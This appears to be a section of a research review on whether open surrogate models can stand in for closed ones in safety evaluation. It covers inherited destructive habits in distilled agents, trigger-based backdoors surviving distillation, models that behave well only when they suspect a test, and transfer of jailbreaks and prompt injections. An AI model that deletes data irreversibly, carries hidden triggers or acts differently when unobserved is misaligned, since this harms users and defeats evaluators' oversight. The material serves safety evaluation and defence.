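An agent calls tools, such as a command for deleting a file, so an inherited habit can do direct damage. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. They then used this model as a teacher, having it write 400 plans for safe tasks such as listing files. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "wipe", and trained a fresh Llama-3.1-8B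 on the rest.

The student was tested on 100 tasks that could be handled destructively or not, such as dealing with a suspicious file. Its first real action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

Two controls show that not all of this increase came from the teacher's habit. A student whose teacher was trained on the same 150 tasks but with reversible actions, such as archiving a file, chose a destructive action 6.9% of the time. A student whose teacher was trained on unrelated harmless tasks did so 16.4% of the time. The teachers' short plans seem to have taught students to act without investigating first, and an agent that does this will sometimes delete something. Without such controls, an evaluator could mistake a side effect of copying for a disposition of the target.

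When the researchers let agents look around before acting and ran their commands in a simulated system, the student's first action was destructive 24.9% of the time, compared with about 5% for the controls. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, the student of the "reversible" teacher in 11.2%, and the original model in 6.4%.

Results varied greatly between training runs. The 35.5% is an average of three students with rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. Removing one plan from the first student's training data raised its rate from 8.8% to 27.8%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model instead, the average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three students scored only 3.6%, well below the original Qwen. An evaluator studying this kind of habit would therefore need to train several copies.

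Inspecting the training data did not solve the problem. Dang and colleagues used a language model to check the filtered plans. It removed one of 1,200, and the average rate afterwards was 41.8%. They could not determine what transmitted the habit. One possibility is the filter itself, which removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so the selection of remaining tasks may have contained information that no single plan did.

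When the prompt forbade destructive actions, students took them in 0–3% of trials in nearly every setup. The inherited habit appeared mainly when the instructions left the choice open, so an evaluator who tested only clear-cut requests would have missed most of it.

### Imprinting across different models

Most of the strong results so far come from students that share their teacher's base model, but an outsider copying a closed model can't start from the same base. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) studies a more realistic case, in which the students have different base models from the teacher and learn from correct answers to ordinary questions.

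Tang and Yen made two altered versions of Qwen3-32B by training each on the same 22 short scenarios with different endings. In one version's endings, the narrator accepts a risk of harm, and in the other's, the narrator avoids it. The two versions and the unmodified model then answered science and technology questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three models answered correctly, so the three sets of training data had the same questions and no harmful requests. The students trained on these answers were smaller models, including Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B.

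The test was ManagerBench, in which a model running some operation has to choose between reaching its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

| Version of Qwen3-32B | Teacher | Qwen2.5-7B student | Granite-4.1-8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-accepting | 24.9% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| Unmodified | 50.6% | 45.6% | 44.7% |
| Harm-avoiding | 56.3% | 58.7% | 51.5% |

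The students of the two altered teachers differed by 27.7 points for Qwen2.5 and 23.5 for Granite, although they were trained on correct answers to identical questions. The teachers differed by 31.4 points. Each student in the table was within about six points of its own teacher, which is encouraging for evaluators who want a text-trained copy to reflect a target's general attitude to risk, though not necessarily its individual choices.

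The result also depended on the teacher. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as the teachers, the differences between students were smaller, and the three Granite students hardly differed at all. An evaluator would not know in advance whether a given target and starting model make a good pair.

The students showed no consistent differences on two tests of how often models comply with harmful requests. This is only weak evidence that refusals don't pass to a copy in this way, because the altered teachers barely differed on those tests either, leaving little difference for the students to inherit. On one test, the harm-accepting Qwen teacher complied with 5.5% of requests and the harm-avoiding teacher with 5.0%.

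Tang and Yen found that part of the signal lay in the roughly 2% of positions in the answers where the two altered teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often words such as "how" and "rather". When training skipped these positions, the difference between students shrank from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Skipping the same number of random positions did not consistently reduce the difference, and having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove it. Someone reading the training text would be unlikely to notice anything that could make the student more willing to accept harm.

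In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, sentiments also passed between model families: training on normal-looking text made models more positive about subjects such as New York City, Catholicism and Stalin. Ordinary text seems to carry traits between different models better than lists of numbers do, perhaps because it gives a teacher many more ways to express them.

### Do hidden triggers survive copying?

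A behavior that depends on a trigger may leave no trace in ordinary text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained two teacher models, one from the Qwen3 family and one from Gemma, to refuse any request that contained a trigger and to answer normally otherwise. The four triggers were a made-up word, two numbers, and a composite of several common words. With the composite trigger, the teachers refused 99% and 100% of triggered prompts.

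Each teacher had two students, one that started from the same base model and one that started from a smaller model in the same family. The students learned from 3,000 number sequences or from answers to 3,000 ordinary questions. In each case the researchers trained one version on the teacher's text and another on the teacher's probabilities for that text. The table shows how often the students refused triggered prompts.

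| What the students learned from | Composite trigger | Average of all four triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting models) | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Text of number sequences | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Text of ordinary answers | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Probabilities for number sequences | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Probabilities for ordinary answers | 57.5% | 31.0% |

Students that learned from text refused no more often than models that had never learned from the teacher. Those that learned from probabilities over ordinary answers refused far more often, and one Gemma student refused 85.5% of the time with the composite trigger. The 57.5% is the average for the most successful trigger, so the 31.0% is a better guide to triggers in general. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

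A Qwen teacher did pass on a broader property through text. Mansurov and colleagues trained another version of the teacher on questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, and had it write number sequences. After training on those sequences, the smaller Qwen student's score on new ARC questions rose from 50.0% to 56.3%, while the score of a student whose teacher lacked the ARC training fell to 47.4%. The Gemma students' scores hardly changed, perhaps because they were already high. Since 3,000 number sequences were enough to raise the Qwen student's science score, the amount of text doesn't explain why the triggers failed to pass on.

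#### Why probabilities reveal what text hides

When the trigger is absent, the teacher answers normally, so its text contains no example of the behavior, but its probabilities can still contain small traces of it. Suppose that 300 of the 3,000 ordinary questions include one of the words in a composite trigger, and that one word alone might raise the probability of a refusal only from 0.001% to 0.1%. There is then a 74% chance that the teacher refuses none of the 300 questions, so the training data for a student that learns from text will probably contain nothing unusual. For a student that learns from probabilities, the data contains a hundredfold rise on each of the 300 questions, and the student can learn that each word makes refusal more likely. When all the words occur together, the effects may add up to a refusal.

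*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found that composite triggers, made of several words, can survive distillation when students learn from the teacher's probabilities. The triggered behavior passed on more strongly when single words from the trigger appeared more often in the student's training data. When the behavior was complying with harmful requests, students complied with up to about 60% of the requests that contained the trigger.

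But some of those students had become unsafe in general. One Qwen student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it. A Mistral student of a Llama-2 teacher complied with about 21% with or without the trigger. The results were clearer for a harmless behavior. When the trigger made the teacher answer in French, the Mistral student did so on 68.6% of triggered prompts and 3.3% of others. A trigger can therefore pass to a student from a different developer if the student has access to the teacher's probabilities.

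The two studies found different results for simple triggers. De Muri and colleagues tested six existing backdoors on Llama-2 and found that students complied with fewer than 6% of triggered harmful requests, even though they learned from probabilities and were the same type of model as their teachers. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, the made-up word and the two numbers made the larger Gemma student refuse 41.5–46% of the time. Those triggers would rarely occur in ordinary questions, so common words can't explain this result. Shared starting weights might explain it, since matching the teacher's probabilities can then move the student's weights toward the teacher's whatever the inputs are. But the Llama-2 students probably shared starting weights with their teachers too.

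Weak teachers may account for some of the difference. Five of De Muri and colleagues' six teachers responded to their own triggers only 10–37% of the time, which left little for a student to inherit. But the sixth teacher responded 93% of the time, and its student still responded only 2% of the time.

Dang and colleagues obtained a similar result with text alone. They trained three teachers to delete things mainly when a trigger phrase was present, and the students' behavior changed by at most one percentage point. Those teachers had learned the habit imperfectly, with destructive rates between 18.4% and 64.4% when the phrase was present. However, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors did pass through seemingly unrelated data.

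#### Measuring an inherited trigger

A narrow test can miss a triggered behavior that a student has inherited. In the study by Mansurov and colleagues, the teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence. When the researchers searched for that exact sentence, every student scored 0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts. The students had learned to refuse in different words. Some replied that they didn't understand the question, and others gave as their reason that the trigger was a typing error.

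A language model judge detected these refusals and agreed with human labels on 49 of 50 examples. An evaluator looking for a target's hidden behavior in a copy should similarly look for the general kind of behavior, not the target's exact words. A refusal that blames a typing error is also easy to mistake for a sensible response, so the evaluator needs to compare answers to the same prompt with and without the suspected trigger.

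### What a well-behaved copy says about the target

Finding no hidden trigger in a copy trained on a target's text is poor evidence that the target has none. In experiments by Mansurov and colleagues, students trained on text from teachers with a trigger refused 1.7% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 2.2% for the starting models. The test therefore gives about the same result whether or not the teacher has a trigger. An evaluator who thought there was a 10% chance that a target had a trigger should still put the chance at about 10% after finding nothing in such a copy.

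Evaluators can use a copy's gradients to find an unknown trigger only if the copy has learned the triggered behavior. It can learn the behavior from text if one of the evaluators' prompts triggers it, but then the behavior is already visible in the target's own answer. A copy trained on full probabilities is more informative, but failing to find a trigger in it would still be far from conclusive, because some copies in these experiments inherited very little.

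Broad traits are easier to study this way, as long as the evaluator can separate what the copy learned from what it already had. If a copy readily deletes files, the evaluator should check whether its starting model does too, and whether a copy made the same way from a different teacher does. If several copies of the target have the habit and the comparison models don't, it is reasonable to test the target for it. Not finding a habit in the copies is less informative, since the Llama-2 students lost most of their teacher's unsafe behavior.

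Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, raises a related problem. Suppose a target behaves well when it suspects a test and badly when it doesn't. Unlike a rare password, the condition for bad behavior holds in most real use, but it seldom holds in the evaluator's prompts. If the evaluator collects 20,000 answers from obvious tests, all of them will show good behavior, and a copy trained on them will have no examples of the bad behavior to learn from. The copy may behave well even in realistic situations, because its training and starting model lead it to.

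None of these experiments used a teacher whose behavior depended on signs of a test, so it is uncertain how much of such a teacher's bad behavior a copy might still inherit from test transcripts, as it would inherit a broad trait. Records of real use would be better training material because they would contain the bad behavior if it occurs. Developers have these records, but outside evaluators usually don't.

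## Do attacks found on a surrogate work on the real model?

A surrogate that reproduces some of the target's behavior may also reproduce its weaknesses. Red-teamers rely on this when they search for attacks on a surrogate and then try them on the target. An attack transfers if an input that causes a failure in one model also causes it in the other.

If two models computed exactly the same function, every attack that worked on one would also work on the other. An attack that fails to transfer therefore shows an input on which the models differ, unless the failure is due to random sampling. The transfer rate, which is the share of successful attacks on the surrogate that also succeed on the target, measures how similarly the models behave on inputs designed to make them fail. Ordinary test questions rarely include such inputs.

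### What predicts transfer?

In 2025 researchers measured how well attacks transferred among 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They combined 33 known jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's refusals, with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 adversarial inputs. Each model answered every input ten times, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful and useful). Any model could be the source of an attack and any other model its target, which gave 380 ordered pairs.

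For nearly one input in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1, so scoring only one answer could have made the attack look like either a complete success or a complete failure.

Attacks transferred better when they were stronger on the source model, as measured by their average score over the ten answers. They also transferred better when the two models represented harmless prompts more similarly. To measure this similarity, the researchers found each prompt's nearest neighbors (the other prompts with the closest activations) in each model and counted how many neighbors the two models shared.

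Suppose each of 100 prompts has four nearest neighbors. In the source model, the neighbors of a question about bread are questions about cake, pizza, yeast and ovens. In the target model, they are questions about cake, yeast, gluten and bakeries. Two of the four match, so the overlap for this prompt is 0.5. The models' similarity is the average overlap across all 100 prompts. Two unrelated models would score about 0.04 by chance. In the study, real pairs rarely scored above 0.5.

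No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, probably because some attacks are strong enough to work on most models. High similarity is therefore a good sign that attacks will carry over, but low similarity doesn't rule it out. Attacks in ordinary language transferred far more often than those that hid the request in a cipher, perhaps because models differ in how well they read ciphers.

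An evaluator can't calculate this similarity for a closed target, because the calculation requires the target's activations. They would have to infer it from the models' outputs or from what they know about how each was trained.

### Can training on harmless answers make weaknesses match?

A correlation between similarity and transfer doesn't show that one causes the other, since similar training data could produce both. So the researchers tried to raise the similarity directly. In three pairs of models, they trained the source on the target's answers to harmless requests, without asking the target anything harmful. They also trained the source on 5,120 of its own refusals to preserve its safeguards.

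In one pair, with a Gemma 2 model as the target and Qwen2.5-14B as the source, representational similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Transfer rose in all three pairs, both for existing jailbreaks and for new attacks tailored to the source. Training on outputs brought the representations closer in these pairs, although the classifiers with swapped directions showed that a close match in outputs doesn't guarantee similar representations.

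This result is the best evidence so far that imitating a target's ordinary behavior can also reproduce its weaknesses, and it suggests that an imitation model may be a better source of attacks than the open model it started from. But the experiment covered only three pairs of fairly small open models. The researchers measured similarity at only one layer, and transfer did not rise and level off in step with it, perhaps because transfer depends on the whole model. They also compared each source only with itself before training, so training on any capable model's answers might have produced some of the improvement.

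An experiment that made models' representations less similar gives the link some support. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) trained five models to represent harmful prompts differently from another model. The success rate of attacks from 20 source models fell to 1.1% or less on all five, with the largest drop on Mistral, from 36% to 1.1%. However, their full method also pushed the models' representations toward refusal, which could have blocked many of the attacks by itself. When they only lowered the similarity, attacks almost never worked, but the models' answers to harmless requests also got worse.

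The same researchers found that similarity predicts transfer much better within a family of models than across families. They measured similarity with CKA, which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another. The rank correlation between CKA and transfer was 0.91 within families and −0.34 across them, so more similar pairs from different families tended to have slightly less transfer. Three other similarity measures showed the same pattern. These results don't directly contradict the 20-model study, which used neighbor overlap, but a higher similarity score may not mean more transfer when the surrogate and target come from different developers.

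### Are capable models becoming more alike?

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as models improve, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. If so, strong open models would become better surrogates for closed ones with each generation, and evaluators might not need to make their surrogates more similar to the target themselves.

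Researchers disagree about how much different models' representations converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) argues for a narrower claim. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger et al. showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned, especially when researchers compare many layers. They corrected for this by measuring how high the scores would be if the inputs were randomly shuffled.

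After the correction, neighbor overlap still rose with model size, but the rise in CKA and other global measures largely disappeared. Larger models are more similar to one another in which inputs they place closest together, but not in how far apart they place them. For example, two models could both place "cake" and "yeast" nearest to "bread", while one puts yeast twice as far away as cake and the other ten times as far.

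The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the way it handles the maximum over layers can remove a trend in CKA. They conclude that the question of global convergence is still open. They also point out that neighbor overlap, the main evidence for the original hypothesis, is a much weaker form of agreement than the hypothesis claims.

Even real convergence may not extend to the parts of a model that matter for safety. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that they were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model selects an answer. Two models could therefore represent a dangerous request similarly and still differ in whether they refuse it. Some of the similarity also comes from the architecture alone, since untrained models had an average similarity (CKA)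 of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones.

### Same training data, different weaknesses

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much shared training data contributes to shared weaknesses. They began with 75 models of 1 billion weights each, from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They then safety-trained two copies of every model on the same examples, changing only the order. Each of the 150 models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

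The table compares pairs of these models. The first column of figures gives the correlation between the two models' non-refusal rates across prompts, corrected for sampling noise. The second shows how many of the prompts with a non-refusal rate of at least 90% on one model also reached that rate on the other.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
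| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Most of the drop comes from changing the pretraining run, and also changing the data makes little difference. Attacks still often have the same result on two models with no pretraining in common, because some jailbreaks are strong and some requests are easy to refuse for any model. When Chang and colleagues removed these general effects from a subset of the prompts, the gap in correlation between pairs of models that share a pretraining run and pairs that share only the data grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

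Even repeating a pretraining run with the same data and random seed gave a correlation of only 0.844. The remaining differences came from hardware, software and tiny variations in how graphics chips calculate. A developer who lost a model's weights and retrained it would therefore get a model with somewhat different weaknesses.

A surrogate from a separate pretraining run can give a rough idea of which attacks are dangerous, but it's a poor guide to which is the most dangerous. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run and 27% of pairs that shared only their data. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on the other in 2.2% of pairs from the same run and 25.3% of pairs that shared only their data.

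The automatic judge missed many refusals, so the absolute rates of non-refusal are too high. But when two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, models from the same run again agreed more closely. The main uncertainty is whether the gap in correlation would be as large in much larger models. Chang and colleagues tested only one dataset at several model sizes, and the gap was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. It might shrink further with size, which would fit the earlier finding by Fehlauer and colleagues that larger models converge faster across seeds.

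### When attacks fail to transfer

Attacks transfer between models less reliably than early reports suggested. In 2023 Zou and colleagues reported that adversarial triggers, short and often meaningless strings added to a request, worked on many models, including closed ones. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested such triggers on 13 open models and found inconsistent transfer. On three of the models, triggers from the source models that Zou and colleagues used did not increase harmful answers. Triggers also failed to transfer reliably between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat.

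Many of these triggers were weak even on the model they came from. Those made for the larger Llama 2 raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average. Based on the 20-model study, attacks like these should transfer poorly, so the two sets of results are compatible. Meade and colleagues also reproduced some of the original transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. They claim only that the method doesn't reliably find transferable triggers, not that such triggers are impossible. The 2025 journal version has a milder title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

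Meade and colleagues also made a copy of Llama2-7B-Chat by training its base model on the chat model's answers. Without any attack, the copy gave harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of unsafe requests across five benchmarks, compared with none for the target. But in general, models that had learned to refuse by imitating examples were much easier to attack than models trained on preferences between answers, as Llama 2 Chat was. An evaluator might therefore find many attacks that work on a copy but mostly fail on the target, even when the copy refuses almost everything the target refuses.

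#### Why attacks through images often fail

Attacks on models that accept both images and text have transferred even less well. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 such models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. An image made to jailbreak one model always worked on that model but had almost no effect on others, even those with the same language model or image-processing component. Making an image that worked on eight models at once didn't help with a ninth.

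Attacks transferred partially between models that started from the same weights and had overlapping training data. An attack that scored about 87.5% on its source model scored 40–60% on these related models, which scored about 15% without it. The attack also weakened as the source model was trained further. On a checkpoint with three times as much training, it scored about 40%, compared with about 30% without the attack. The image worked almost as well on the target as on the models it was made from only when the researchers attacked eight models closely related to the target at once.

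Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain this by distinguishing changes to a model's input from changes to its internal representations. Suppose a model turns an input x into a list of H numbers φ(x) and outputs the dot product w · φ(x). A second model rotates the list by a matrix Q⁻¹ and compensates by using the weights Qᵀw. Its output is always the same, because

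(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

Any change to x therefore affects both models equally. But adding a vector δ to the internal list changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation, the strongest attack on the first model is as likely to push the second model's output in the wrong direction as in the right one. Its effect on the second model is typically 1/√H as large as on the first, or about 1.6% when H is 4,096.

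The models that Schaeffer and colleagues studied use an adapter to convert images into a form the language model can process. Each model's adapter does this differently, so an image acts more like a change to the model's internal representations than like ordinary text. Consistent with this explanation, Gupta and colleagues found that text attacks on similar models could transfer, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the target. Attacks on internal representations also transferred between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, and these versions had nearly identical representations.

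Image attacks may become more transferable as attackers adapt. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a 2026 contest that included image attacks, in which the organizers first scored entries on known models and then added a hidden one. The team that led on the known models finished fifth, while another rose from eighteenth to second after redesigning its attacks to transfer. Success on the known models was a poor guide to success on the hidden one, even among entrants who were trying to win on both.

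### Attacks on leading models

How well an attack transfers to leading models depends heavily on which model it came from. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to take control of AI agents through instructions hidden in emails, web pages or code. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on up to 15 models.

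The overall attack success rate ranged from 2.5% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, but there were only 44 such attacks. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1% succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. Many attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so even a perfect surrogate would not have shown 100% transfer.

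This is discouraging for evaluators who use open surrogates, because these are often easier to attack than the target. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar asymmetry between two small open models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which attacks found on OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also transferred better than most. Evaluators who can choose their surrogates should therefore include one that is hard to attack, even if another gives answers more like the target's.

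The asymmetry also suggests another explanation for part of the 20-model study's training result. The source models learned from their own refusals as well as from the target's answers. If that made them harder to attack, the attacks that still worked on them would have been stronger, and might have transferred better even if the source models had become no more similar to the target.

Other recent results vary widely. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks developed on a single open model transferred to leading closed models at high rates. *APort Vault* (2026), which tests whether agents can be tricked into making payments, found much less transfer. Of 2,809 attacks replayed on 14 models at its middle difficulty levels, 83 worked on at least one model, 43 of them on exactly one and none on more than five. At a level where the instructions told the model to comply, 13 attacks worked on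 thirteen of the models.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers define success. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) replayed attacks developed on one generation of Google's Gemma models on the others. Only 1.4–7.9% produced harmful content, compared with 12.3–33.7% on the generation they came from. An earlier version of the paper counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which gave rates of up to 52%, but most of those answers were harmless. Evaluators comparing transfer rates across studies first need to check that the studies define success the same way.

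With closed products, the outcome also depends on filters outside the model. Meade and colleagues avoided drawing conclusions from closed models because outsiders don't know which filters and hidden instructions a company uses or whether it has already blocked a published attack. Suppose an attack gets a harmful answer from both the surrogate and the target 40% of the time, and the company's filter catches nine in ten of the target's harmful answers. The evaluator sees a 4% success rate on the target and might conclude that the two models are very different, although they are equally vulnerable to the attack. The 4% figure is right for the product, but measuring the model's own vulnerability requires running the attack with the filter switched off, which usually only the developer can do.

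## Can an open model be used to explain or monitor a closed one?

An evaluator can check an attack found on a surrogate by trying it on the target, but an explanation is harder to check because outsiders can't see how a closed model arrives at its answers. An auditor who studies Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o therefore needs evidence that the two models give the same answers for the same reasons. Chlenski and colleagues looked for it in the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which are still available for some closed models.

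### What log-probabilities reveal

Their main experiments used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. The raw score of a token t is the dot product z · u(t), where z is the prompt's embedding (the model's internal state just before it answers) and u(t) is the token's unembedding. The log-probability of a token is its raw score minus a constant C, which depends on the scores of all tokens in the vocabulary. An outsider who sees only a few log-probabilities can't calculate C, but C is the same for "true" and "false", so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

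ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z · v, where v = u(true) − u(false).

The quantity ℓ is called the log-odds. It is the projection of z onto v (how far z extends in the direction of v) multiplied by the length of v. Two log-probabilities therefore reveal the model's internal state only along the direction of v. If z had only two numbers and v were (1, 0), the states (2, 5) and (2, −40) would both have log-odds of 2.

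### Four levels of fidelity

Prediction fidelity measures how closely the log-odds of a surrogate S follow those of a target T across many questions:

F_pred = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T).

Here r² is the squared correlation between the two models' log-odds. It is 1 if a fixed linear formula converts one model's log-odds into the other's, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Attribution fidelity concerns the reasons for an answer. The researchers remove one sentence from the prompt and measure how much the log-odds change. This change, Δℓ, is the sentence's attribution, and it is positive if the sentence had pushed the model toward "true". Attribution fidelity compares these changes across all sentences in all prompts:

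F_attr = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T).

Suppose the question is whether the Harbor Museum is free on Sundays. With the full passage, both models give "true" a probability of 90%, so their log-odds are ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. The table shows what happens when one sentence is missing.

| Sentence removed | Target: P(true) | Target: attribution | Surrogate: P(true) | Surrogate: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Harbor Museum belongs to the city." | 85% | 0.46 | 40% | 2.60 |
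| "City museums are free on Sundays." | 30% | 3.04 | 80% | 0.81 |
| "The Harbor Museum opened in 1921." | 90% | 0 | 90% | 0 |

The two models make identical predictions. But an auditor who studied only the surrogate would report that the target relies mostly on who owns the museum, when the target relies mostly on the rule about Sundays.

Mechanistic fidelity compares what happens inside two open models when the same sentence is missing. If Δz is the change in the internal state, then

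Δℓ = Δz · v = |Δz| · |v| · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between Δz and v. Researchers can compare the size of the change, |Δz|, or its direction relative to the answer, cos θ. They can also compare attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token.

Cross-level fidelity measures how well a signal inside the surrogate, such as its attention a_S to each sentence, predicts the target's attributions:

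F_cross = r²(a_S, Δℓ_T).

This matters most for explaining a closed model, because it compares the surrogate's internals with something an outsider can measure on the target.

### Results on eleven models

Chlenski and colleagues compared four Qwen 2.5 models, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 3,270 BoolQ questions. They split the prompts, including the instructions and the questions, into 27,516 sentences and removed them one at a time. The table gives the median over pairs of models.

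| What is compared | Models | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | All eleven | 0.718 |
| Attributions | All eleven | 0.451 |
| Attention to each sentence | Five open models | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change | Five open models | 0.843 |
| Direction of the internal change | Five open models | 0.201 |
| One model's attention and another's attributions | Open surrogates, any target | 0.002 |

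Attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity in all 55 pairs. Random variation between runs explains little of this gap, since even the noisiest pair could have reached an attribution fidelity of 0.913. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered the median attribution fidelity to 0.168, so a surrogate is worse at identifying which words mattered than which sentences did.

Attention was very similar across models but barely predicted whether a sentence pushed another model toward "true" or "false", partly because attention is never negative, while attributions can be. When the researchers ignored the direction of each effect, one model's average attention explained about 20% of the variation in how much sentences mattered to another, and 14% when they counted only sentences from the passage. An auditor who finds that two models attend to the same sentences therefore has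 weak evidence that they use those sentences in the same way.

The size of the internal change was more informative. On passage sentences, it explained 42.5% of the variation in how much those sentences affected another model. Agreement between open models on this measure was 0.843, but that figure is high partly because removing an instruction greatly changes every model's internal state. On passage sentences alone, agreement was 0.599.

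The researchers also tried rewriting the instructions. On 400 questions from ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84. But when the researchers replaced the original instructions with each of ten alternative sets, the resulting shifts in the two models' log-odds were only weakly correlated, with an average r² of 0.095. Two models from the same developer can therefore give similar answers and still react differently to a change in wording.

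### How much of the agreement is about the right answer?

The gap between predictions and attributions arises partly because two models can have high prediction fidelity just by both being competent. A competent model has high log-odds when the correct answer is "true" and low log-odds when it is "false", so any two competent models have two matching clusters of log-odds, which alone can produce a high r². Suppose both models average +5 on true questions and −5 on an equal number of false ones, with unrelated scatter around those averages (a standard deviation of 2). Their prediction fidelity is then about 0.74, even though one model's confidence doesn't help us predict the other's once we know the correct answer.

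Attributions largely avoid this problem. Each is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the model's general lean toward the correct answer cancels out. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, prediction fidelity was 0.66 overall but 0.42 and 0.35 when the researchers separated the questions by correct answer. The table shows the medians for all pairs.

| Questions | Predictions | Attributions |
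|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Chlenski and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement on behavior. They qualify this in the later version, since the gap narrows when the correct answer is held fixed and reverses when both models are also right. The reversal is hard to interpret because including only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation.

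Attribution fidelity hardly changed when the researchers split the questions by correct answer, so the finding that models often differ in their reasons still holds. Prediction fidelity remains useful for choosing a surrogate because its rank correlation with attribution fidelity was 0.94 across the 55 pairs. The pairs that agreed most on answers tended to agree most on reasons.

### When a surrogate's explanation is more likely to hold

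An auditor can sometimes tell from the surrogate alone whether the surrogate's explanation will fit the target. For each question, Chlenski and colleagues found the sentence in the passage that most strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer and measured how much Qwen's log-odds depended on it. In the third of questions where this dependence was strongest, the most influential sentence was the same for Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the remaining questions.

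On the same top third, picking a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time. Results were similar for five other targets and with Llama 3.1-8B as the surrogate. The surrogate's confidence could not replace this test, because its most influential sentence was no more likely to match the target's on the questions where the surrogate was most confident.

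The test worked much better when the surrogate answered "true", because one sentence in the passage usually states the fact. A "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, and removing a sentence can't reveal that. The surrogate also explained the target's mistakes poorly. When a target got a question wrong and Qwen got it right, their most influential sentences matched only 40–49% of the time, even in the top third. This is a serious limitation because auditors often want to explain errors.

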